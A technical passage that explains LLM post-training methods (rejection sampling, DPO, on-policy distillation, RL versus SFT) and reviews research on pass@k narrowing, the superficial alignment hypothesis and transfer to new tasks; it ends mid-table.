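**Fine-tuning on the model's own best answers.** In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest, so correct answers have a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. If the model writes eight answers to the Australia question and two are "Canberra", this gives the same SFT step calculated earlier, which raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.25 to 0.49. An RL step with scores of 1 and 0 and no baseline points in the same direction but is a quarter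 as large.

Rejection sampling differs from RL mainly in how often the model writes new answers and in what happens to the wrong ones. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO runs that draw answers from an updated model 300 times with a repeated form of rejection sampling that does so 3 times. Rejection sampling also discards wrong answers, so the model can't learn from them. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which training only by penalising wrong answers often matched or exceeded ordinary RL.

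If the model writes enough answers before any training and a checker removes the incorrect ones, the remaining answers are samples from Dymetman's filtered model. SFT on these answers minimises forward KL to the filtered model. RL with a weak penalty has nearly the same target but minimises reverse KL. Forward KL rises when the trained model stops giving a correct answer that the original model gave, so the two methods can produce different amounts of variety even with the same starting model and checker.

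**Direct preference optimisation.** DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, which the current model need not have written, but it gives the rejected answer a negative weight. The weights are β(1 − P) for the preferred answer and −β(1 − P) for the rejected one, where P is the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the labeller's choice. As the model learns the preference, P rises and both weights shrink towards zero.

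Suppose a labeller prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". At first the model equals the reference model, so P = 0.5, and with β = 0.5 the weights are 0.25 and −0.25. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the logit for "Canberra" by 0.25, lowers the one for "Sydney" by the same amount and leaves the others alone. The probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.25 to 0.31 and that of "Sydney" falls from 0.20 to 0.15, but the probability of the quiz question only falls from 0.40 to 0.39. The comparison contains no information about whether to answer at all. SFT before DPO helps, because SFT makes continuations that are not answers less likely.

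In **on-policy distillation**, the student model writes the text, as in RL, but a teacher model supplies a weight of ln p_teacher − ln p_student for every token. If the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the weight is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. If the student gives "Canberra" 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.97, the weight is about +1.4. Averaged over the student's text, these updates minimise reverse KL to the teacher.

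In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's weights penalise the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the final answer, which is predictable from the reasoning before it.

Having a weight for every token, instead of one score per answer, made training much faster. In one experiment, RL improved Qwen3-8B-Base at mathematics, and the improved model then served as a teacher for the original base model. The student reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The model wrote its own text in both cases, so the speed-up came mainly from the more detailed signal. The comparison excludes the computation used to train the teacher, even though RL had to find a successful way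 of reasoning before distillation could copy it.

The Qwen team's results, which the article reproduces, show a similar pattern. SFT on a teacher's answers brought a model to 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. RL then raised its score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 processor-hours, whereas on-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4 percent in 1,800.

**RL during pretraining.** Bansal and colleagues applied RL to their one-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining on 50 billion tokens. After 4 billion tokens, RL could raise accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent, although some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, and it gave higher single-attempt accuracy than SFT with one worked solution per problem. RL used only the final answers, so worked solutions were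 not necessary for this task.

The pretraining text still limited what RL could do. On harder competition problems, direct RL was less effective than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times as large did.

Bansal and colleagues also averaged the SFT and RL gradients in each step. Of the recipes that used one worked solution per problem, this gave the best chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts. RL can also overlap with pretraining if ordinary text determines the reward. For example, a model could write some reasoning before predicting the next word of a web page, and earn a reward when the prediction is right. Training would then use a human-written target to reinforce the model's own reasoning.

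### Why RL helps when it adds no information

A program that checks answers supplies new information each time it runs. Scoring more answers with a reward model adds no information about what people want, because everything the model has learned about their preferences comes from the comparisons it was trained on. Yet RLHF usually works better than training directly on the same comparisons with DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues tried to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025).

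Under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimising a language model against it provably leads to the same model as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences. Both must also reach their exact optimum. The separate reward model would then be unnecessary, because DPO reaches the same result without it.

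Their experiments on summarising posts gave a different result. They trained offline and online versions with the same DPO loss and settings. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on those same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries more often. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

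Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples made the optimisation easier. Both methods used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a better penalty could not explain the gap either. The reward model was also more accurate on held-out comparisons than the preferences implied by a DPO-trained model, and that difference needed explaining too.

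They favour the explanation that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one, and illustrate this with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires a policy that gives the correct turn in every cell. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a simple model that judges answers, but too small to train the more complicated policy that writes them directly. RL then searches for a policy whose answers the simple model rates highly, which rules out many other policies that would fit the comparisons equally well.

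For summaries, a reward model much smaller than the writer selected the best of several candidates about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging is the simpler task. The explanation also predicts that the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When summaries were only two words long, the online method's improvement shrank to about 1 percentage point. Online training gave no improvement when summaries were scored by the words they shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out.

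Both tests support the explanation, but they also changed the length of the summaries or the measure of quality, and either change could have reduced the gap for other reasons. All the experiments used one family of models and one kind of task. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage for RL in conversations and agent tasks that require planning over many steps.

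## Whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones

OpenAI's researchers concluded from InstructGPT that post-training mainly "unlocks" abilities a base model already has. A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalised this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use in its answers. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

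"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a model learns almost all of its abilities in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without RL. They wrote 200 of the answers in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and took most of the others from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 percent. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns even though its training examples included none, and adding 30 such conversations made it much better at this.

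Style affects which answer people prefer, so these comparisons favour a model that has learned mainly style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to those problems, using the LIMA team's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA copy's answers 84 percent of the time.

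Accuracy also kept rising as the researchers added examples. In mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, it grew roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 5, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting improved little after the first 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes were still declining with the full training set.

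The extra examples may have taught the models to reason or made an existing skill more reliable. The original hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so it cannot be used to tell which happened.

### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the hypothesis in a measurable form. They define the complexity of a task T, at a chosen level of performance δ, as

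C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

If the program can use a model with parameters θ, and the size of θ doesn't count towards the program's length, this becomes the conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ). A program that solved 90 percent of school mathematics problems without a model would have to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can run a pretrained model needs to supply only what the model lacks. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

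No general algorithm can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contain a prompt. Others contain training examples, which the program uses to fine-tune the model before running it. The longest contain corrections to the model's parameters. Each program proves that its score can be reached at its length, though a shorter program may reach the same score.

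The model compresses the prompts and examples, which links a program's length to the model's loss. Storing a continuation that has probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. In the Australia example, "Canberra" takes 2 bits, because the base model gives it a probability of 0.25. A composer's birthday takes 8.5 bits if the model gives every date the same probability. An example answer therefore adds little to the program's length if the model was already likely to write it.

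Some very short programs worked well. A 545-byte program, the size of about 90 words of uncompressed text, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2 percent, and a 151-kilobyte program, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4 percent. Without such a program, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. For translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The Olmo 3 models came from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining, so the instruction data that their developers add in midtraining did not contribute.

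These figures are compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy keeps rising with more data. The first program took Olmo 3 32B to 72 percent, and the next 6 points needed a program about 277 times as long. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. Whether adaptation is superficial therefore depends on how good the result has to be, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a cut-off.

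By this measure, pretraining made high scores possible, and post-training made them reachable with a much shorter program. With randomly initialised parameters, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K with any program the researchers tried. The pretrained model could reach 67.6 percent, but only with a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte brought little further gain. Post-training also raised the best achievable score, for SmolLM3 from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. However, the post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems, so practice on this task may explain part of the effect.

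A short program can still be hard to find, just as a burglar may need thousands of attempts to find a safe's combination of only a few digits. Program length doesn't measure the data and computation used in the search. For example, Morris and colleagues raised a model's mathematics score with 26 bytes, but finding those bytes took an RL run that scored many sampled answers.

### One attempt and many attempts

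During RL, a model's average accuracy on a test, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on the AIME, can rise because the model solves new problems, or because it more often solves problems that it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

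and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves one with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other with probability 0.05. After RL, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0. The averages are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
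| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The RL-trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model could solve with enough attempts.

Maximising the RL objective would not cause this loss. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy would solve the two problems with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.28, outperforming the base model at every k. If RL narrows a model's range, the cause must be how training approaches the optimum. When the model samples eight answers per question, 66 percent of groups (0.95⁸) for the harder problem contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. Meanwhile, training steps on other problems change the same parameters and may reduce the probability of solving the harder problem from 0.05 to nearly zero.

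Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models when they compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during RL, while pass@256 declined.

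With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is very unlikely to do so by luck.

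Loss of variety explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the RL-trained model, which makes it choose unlikely tokens more often, until its output was as varied as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model when k, the number of attempts per problem, was large. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and adding a small KL penalty lowered pass@128 further.

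By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did clearly better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently, whereas imitating a teacher can add new ones. This is the opposite of the common view that SFT only copies solutions and RL discovers them.

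*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports more evenly matched losses and gains. After GRPO training, a model no longer solved 6.3 percent of the problems its base model could solve, but it newly solved 5.4 percent. If these figures rest on 256 attempts per problem, the most in the paper's tests, both are partly due to chance. A problem with a 0.3 percent chance of being solved on each attempt remains unsolved in 46 percent of sets of 256 attempts, so it can seem lost or newly solved when the model's ability to solve it has not changed.

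### Whether RL itself causes the narrowing

Bansal and colleagues offer another explanation. When they applied RL directly to checkpoints of their one-billion-parameter model, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose substantially. When SFT came first, it greatly increased pass@32, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refined those solutions instead of finding others.

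SFT doesn't always restrict variety. Each training problem came with about 23 worked solutions, but the main experiment used only one per problem. When the researchers trained on all of them, SFT alone gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than both direct RL and SFT followed by RL. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher's solutions can widen a model's range.

An earlier SFT stage can't be the whole explanation for the narrowing, though. Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also applied RL directly to base models, and the base models still won at large k. The two sets of experiments differ in at least three ways that could matter:

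- **Number of attempts.** Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, and many of Yue and colleagues' crossovers came later.
- **Strength of the base model.** A small model with 50 billion tokens of pretraining has more to gain on school mathematics than Qwen2.5-32B has.
- **Pretraining data.** If the mathematical material in Qwen's pretraining text contained many worked solutions, it may have had the same effect as an SFT stage.

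*Echo Chamber* (2025) lends some support to the last of these. In models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets, RL amplified one kind of output from the mixture and suppressed the others. This kind of narrowing can happen without a separate SFT stage, as long as the pretraining text contains several styles of answer.

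Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a case between the two in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They applied RL directly to Qwen3-4B-Base and tested the resulting model on 120 AIME problems. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent and pass@16 from 30 to 40 percent. This fits Bansal and colleagues' result at moderate k and is compatible with a crossover at larger k.

### Moves that were nearly absent

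It is hard to measure how likely a model is to use a particular idea in ordinary text, because the idea can be worded in countless ways. A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, and a program can check each one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between people, with each move written as four tokens. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

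The researchers estimated the probability of each move by sampling 128 pieces of reasoning per puzzle and averaging the resulting move probabilities. They compared the models before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, leaving the correct one outside the top three.

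If RL only sharpened the earlier policy, a single exponent, applied at every position, would turn the old move probabilities into the new ones. Shen and colleagues tested this and found only a moderate fit, with exponents that varied widely between positions, so RL had done more than sharpen the policy.

Even so, repeated sampling could find a move with a probability just under 5 percent. At 4 percent, the move would appear at least once in 64 attempts 93 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who count a problem as solvable if any of many attempts succeeds. The two groups also agree about larger k. RL steadily improved pass@1 in chess, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Shen and colleagues attribute this to RL also strengthening wrong moves, which partly cancels the gains from newly promoted correct ones.

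How well a model did after RL depended heavily on its pretraining. Across the combinations of model size and pretraining that the researchers tested, models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher on puzzles after the same amount of RL computation. The rank correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of 0.93 for the smallest amount of RL computation and 0.99 for the largest. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The researchers found a similar pattern in mathematics when they applied SFT and RL to 14 checkpoints from the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter language model.

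This correlation would appear whether RL only brings out existing abilities or builds new ones out of pretrained parts. Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who argue that RL does build new abilities this way, and Sun and colleagues, who saw sudden success on some problems and outright failure on others.

The chess results also bear on how to divide computation between pretraining and RL. For the smallest model in that comparison, with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as total computation grew. When the total was small, more pretraining helped more than extra RL. For pass@16, this was often true even at larger totals.

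### A few decisive tokens

Zhang and colleagues looked for the places in an answer where RL makes a difference. They ran the base model and its RL-trained version on the same text. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's choice, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. Replacing only those tokens, about 4 percent of positions, brought pass@1 to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from RL.

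The RL-trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with just "Alright" raised its score from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from something the base model could already do. Starting with "Alright" may make the model more likely to continue with a long, careful solution.

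Replacing the later tokens mattered more, adding another 5.2 points to the gain from replacing the opening word. When the program instead used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models differed, it gained only 1.5 points. A method that sharpens the base model's probabilities over whole answers improved results on easier problems but did no better on the AIME than always taking the most likely token. The RL-trained model's choices therefore contained information that was missing from the base model's probabilities.

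The mixture of the two models also produced more varied solutions than the RL-trained model alone. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 percent of problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL-trained model. A model can apparently keep most of the accuracy that RL adds and still produce a wider range of solutions. Because the method needs both models at every step, Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to find where the gain occurs, not as a practical product.

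Studies of the network's internals also suggest that the change is limited. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR altered the probabilities of the model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that RLVR-trained models often behaved much like a linear approximation around the base model, in which the internal features stay almost fixed and training changes how the model uses them. A small internal change can still have large effects. The few replaced tokens nearly doubled the average length of the base model's answers, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, even though the base model wrote 96 percent of the text.

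### Reweighting and extending reach

Li and Liu argue that the names SFT and RL are a poor guide to whether training has created an ability. They look instead at a model's accessible support, meaning everything it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Mathematical possibility is too weak a standard, because the softmax gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability. Training that makes accessible behaviour more reliable is capability elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is capability creation. They distinguish four cases:

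| Before post-training | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|
| The model produces the behaviour in ordinary sampling | Make it more reliable |
| The model produces it rarely, over many attempts | Find the rare successes and reinforce them |
| The model could take the first steps but loses its way | Preserve partial progress, for example through search, tools or rewards for single steps |
| The model practically never produces it | Supply new information, such as a teacher's solutions or more pretraining |

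The first two cases are elicitation, and the last needs something from outside the model. In the Australia example, every increase in the probability of "Canberra" was elicitation, because the base model already gave that answer a quarter of the time.

In the third case, eliciting existing abilities can come close to creating a new one. Suppose that a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It would complete the solution about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raised the probability to 0.99 per step, the model would succeed 61 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes it could not produce the complete solution. RL that scores only the final answer would never sample a success on the full problem, but it might teach the steps through shorter problems.

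The distinction between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one depends on the number of attempts allowed. A solution with a probability of 0.0001 per attempt has a 0.6 percent chance of appearing in 64 attempts, but is almost certain to appear in 100,000. An experimenter would therefore conclude after 64 samples that RL had created the ability, but after 100,000 that RL had brought it out. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the sampling budget, and ask researchers to name the mechanism behind a gain as well as report it.

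Guessable answers are a further problem for the sampling test. If a base model has no information about a composer's birthday and considers each date equally likely, it will name the right one at least once in 256 attempts about half the time. The answer is then accessible by the sampling test, but an RL run that rewarded the correct date would be teaching the model a fact, using information from the checker. Large-k results are therefore more informative for proofs and programs than for short answers, unless somebody reads the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did.

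Li and Liu's framework also implies that SFT and RL need a fairer comparison. If RL has a checker and SFT has only a fixed set of demonstrations, RL may do better because the checker picks out rare successes. A better baseline would be rejection sampling, in which the same checker filters the model's answers before SFT.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the range of problems a model could solve. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, half of which it had never solved, and then applied RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests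 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the improvement can't be attributed to RL alone. But the teacher supplied only 20 solutions per round. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples let the model occasionally solve some problems it could not solve before, which gave RL successes to reinforce. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that difficult problems added little to overall accuracy during RL but did the most to expand the range of problems the model could solve. According to the paper, this explains why long RL runs can extend a model's range in fields where the base model struggles.

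Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems that people had already solved. In 2026, much stronger models trained on all three signals proved conjectures that had been open for decades. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. No training text contained these proofs, so the finished systems can produce mathematics that nobody had demonstrated to them. We can't tell from the proofs alone which stage of training gave the models this ability. To find out, a laboratory would have to give the checkpoints from before and after each stage the same problem, the same tools and the same number of attempts. Even that comparison might be inconclusive, because a base model's chance of writing a long proof could be far too small to measure by sampling.

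## Transfer to new tasks and loss of old abilities

Every gradient step changes parameters that the model uses in all contexts, so training on one task can help or harm performance on others. Many researchers summarise the difference between the two main kinds of post-training with the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which comes from the title of a paper about a card game and a navigation task.

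### Changing the rules after training

In the card game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the model receives four cards and has to combine their values into an expression that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. With a king, a 6 and two 4s, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 is a solution under the training rule. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the model has to find another expression, such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4.

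In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT. From that starting point they continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. With the changed rules, the models succeeded at these rates (for navigation, the figure is the share of correct steps):

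| Task with changed rules | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The results were similar when the pictures changed instead of the rules. Training with RL on routes in New York raised the success rate on routes in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1 percent.

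RL transferred only modestly to the new card values, and the gain depended on the number of rounds of checking. A checker commented on each attempt, and the model could try again. Under the changed rule, RL added 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 points with one. The collapse after SFT is more striking than the gain from RL.

RL also depended on prior SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the card game, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker could not extract an answer.

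### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same difference in more realistic training. Among more than 20 openly available reasoning models, those trained with RL carried their gains in mathematics over to other subjects more consistently than those trained with SFT. These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base themselves on about 47,000 mathematics examples. SFT used correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and RL used only the final answers. The average scores on four tests of each kind were:

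| Tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT on mathematics raised the average score on other reasoning tasks by 15 points, so in this case it did more than memorise. The largest losses were on tasks that need little reasoning, but some reasoning scores also fell, including a coding score that dropped from 29.7 to 21.9. The score on a hallucination test fell from 35.7 to 2.3, probably because the model often failed to answer in the expected form, which is different from losing knowledge.

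### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou and colleagues point out that such comparisons give both methods the same problems but not the same number of answers. In their experiments, RL sampled eight answers to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, while SFT in the usual setup would see one correct answer to each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in both ways and measured its average score on twelve tests of general reasoning, in subjects such as science, planning and medicine. They then increased the number of SFT answers to match RL:

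| Training | Number of answers | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| RL | 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 16,000 | 34.9 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 15,000 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 138,000 | 44.4 |

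SFT did as well as RL when it was trained on enough answers from the right source. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test questions alone, and the researchers trained each model only once. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. These results are good evidence that SFT can match RL, but weak evidence that it can do better.

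The answers used in the successful SFT run came mostly from a model already trained with RL. Training on the same number of answers from the larger Qwen3-14B brought the score to only 36.7. SFT could transfer what a model had learned through RL, but this experiment does not show that SFT could have worked as well without RL.

About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, and SFT trained the model to imitate them too. SFT on just the 39,000 correct ones did slightly worse than RL. Wrong answers may help because most of their steps are sound. Qwen3-32B graded a sample of them and rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91 percent.

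When Hou and colleagues used fewer distinct answers and repeated them to keep the total computation the same, general reasoning got worse, so the extra computation did not cause the improvement.

### Rare methods of solution

Their explanation is that a larger set of solutions contains more examples of rarely used methods. Suppose one solution in 1,000 uses a parity argument, which depends on whether a number is odd or even. A set of 15,000 solutions would contain about 15 parity arguments, and a set of 138,000 about 138.

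To measure this, the researchers had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, including Vieta's formulas and the pigeonhole principle. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Sampling one answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and sampling eight per problem covered 132. The answers sampled during RL covered 137.

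They also proved a version of the claim for a very simple network in which each question has K correct answers, each corresponding to a different method. How strongly the network learns a method through SFT depends on how often that method appears in the data. On new questions that require a particular method, the network succeeds almost always if the method made up at least 1/ln K of the data, and at most half the time if it made up 1/K or less. With RL, every correct answer is rewarded equally, and the network learns all the methods about equally well. But the proof assumes that RL optimises the exact average reward, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a model may never sample a rare method.

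As a control, Hou and colleagues removed solutions that used rare methods from the SFT data. The resulting model used those methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 108 for the model trained on the unfiltered data. Training on rare methods therefore leads a model to use them on other tasks, though this training may not account for the whole improvement in scores.

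More data may have improved scores partly by teaching the model to finish its answers properly, as well as to use more methods. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10 percent. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1 percent, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70 percent of the gap between that model's average score and the RL-trained model's.

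RL also concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, since those that the model always or never solves contribute nothing to the update. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models for images and text, attributes part of RL's advantage to this and proposes filtering SFT data to get a similar effect. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that SFT transferred better when they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL.

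### Prompts, training length and model strength

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained on correct moves solved 98 percent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the commands, for example by using 1 for "up". When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the model's moves by the old ones, it succeeded 93 percent of the time. The model had learned to solve the puzzle and to ignore the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

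When they used random words for the commands in each training example, the model had to read the instructions, and it solved 84 to 92 percent of puzzles with unfamiliar names. In the card game, varied prompts helped with some new values but not with Chu and colleagues' test. That test changes the rule and also introduces 11, 12 and 13, numbers that never occurred in the basic training set. Worked reasoning made the difference there:

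| Training | Qwen, values 11–13 | Llama, values 11–13 | Qwen, five cards | Llama, five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 7% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts and worked reasoning | 89% | 89% | 29% | 23% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 80% | 76% | 22% | 37% |

SFT with both improvements matched or beat RL on most of the tests, but not when Llama was tested with five cards. As in Hou and colleagues' study, the worked reasoning came from a model already trained with RL, here on the same tasks.

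Transfer also depends on the length of training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, transfer was weak, as Huan and colleagues had reported. Scores on several other subjects fell at first, then recovered, and ended above the base model's after eight passes. While the scores were low, the model wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive approaches.

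They also compared different kinds of training solutions:

| SFT data | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
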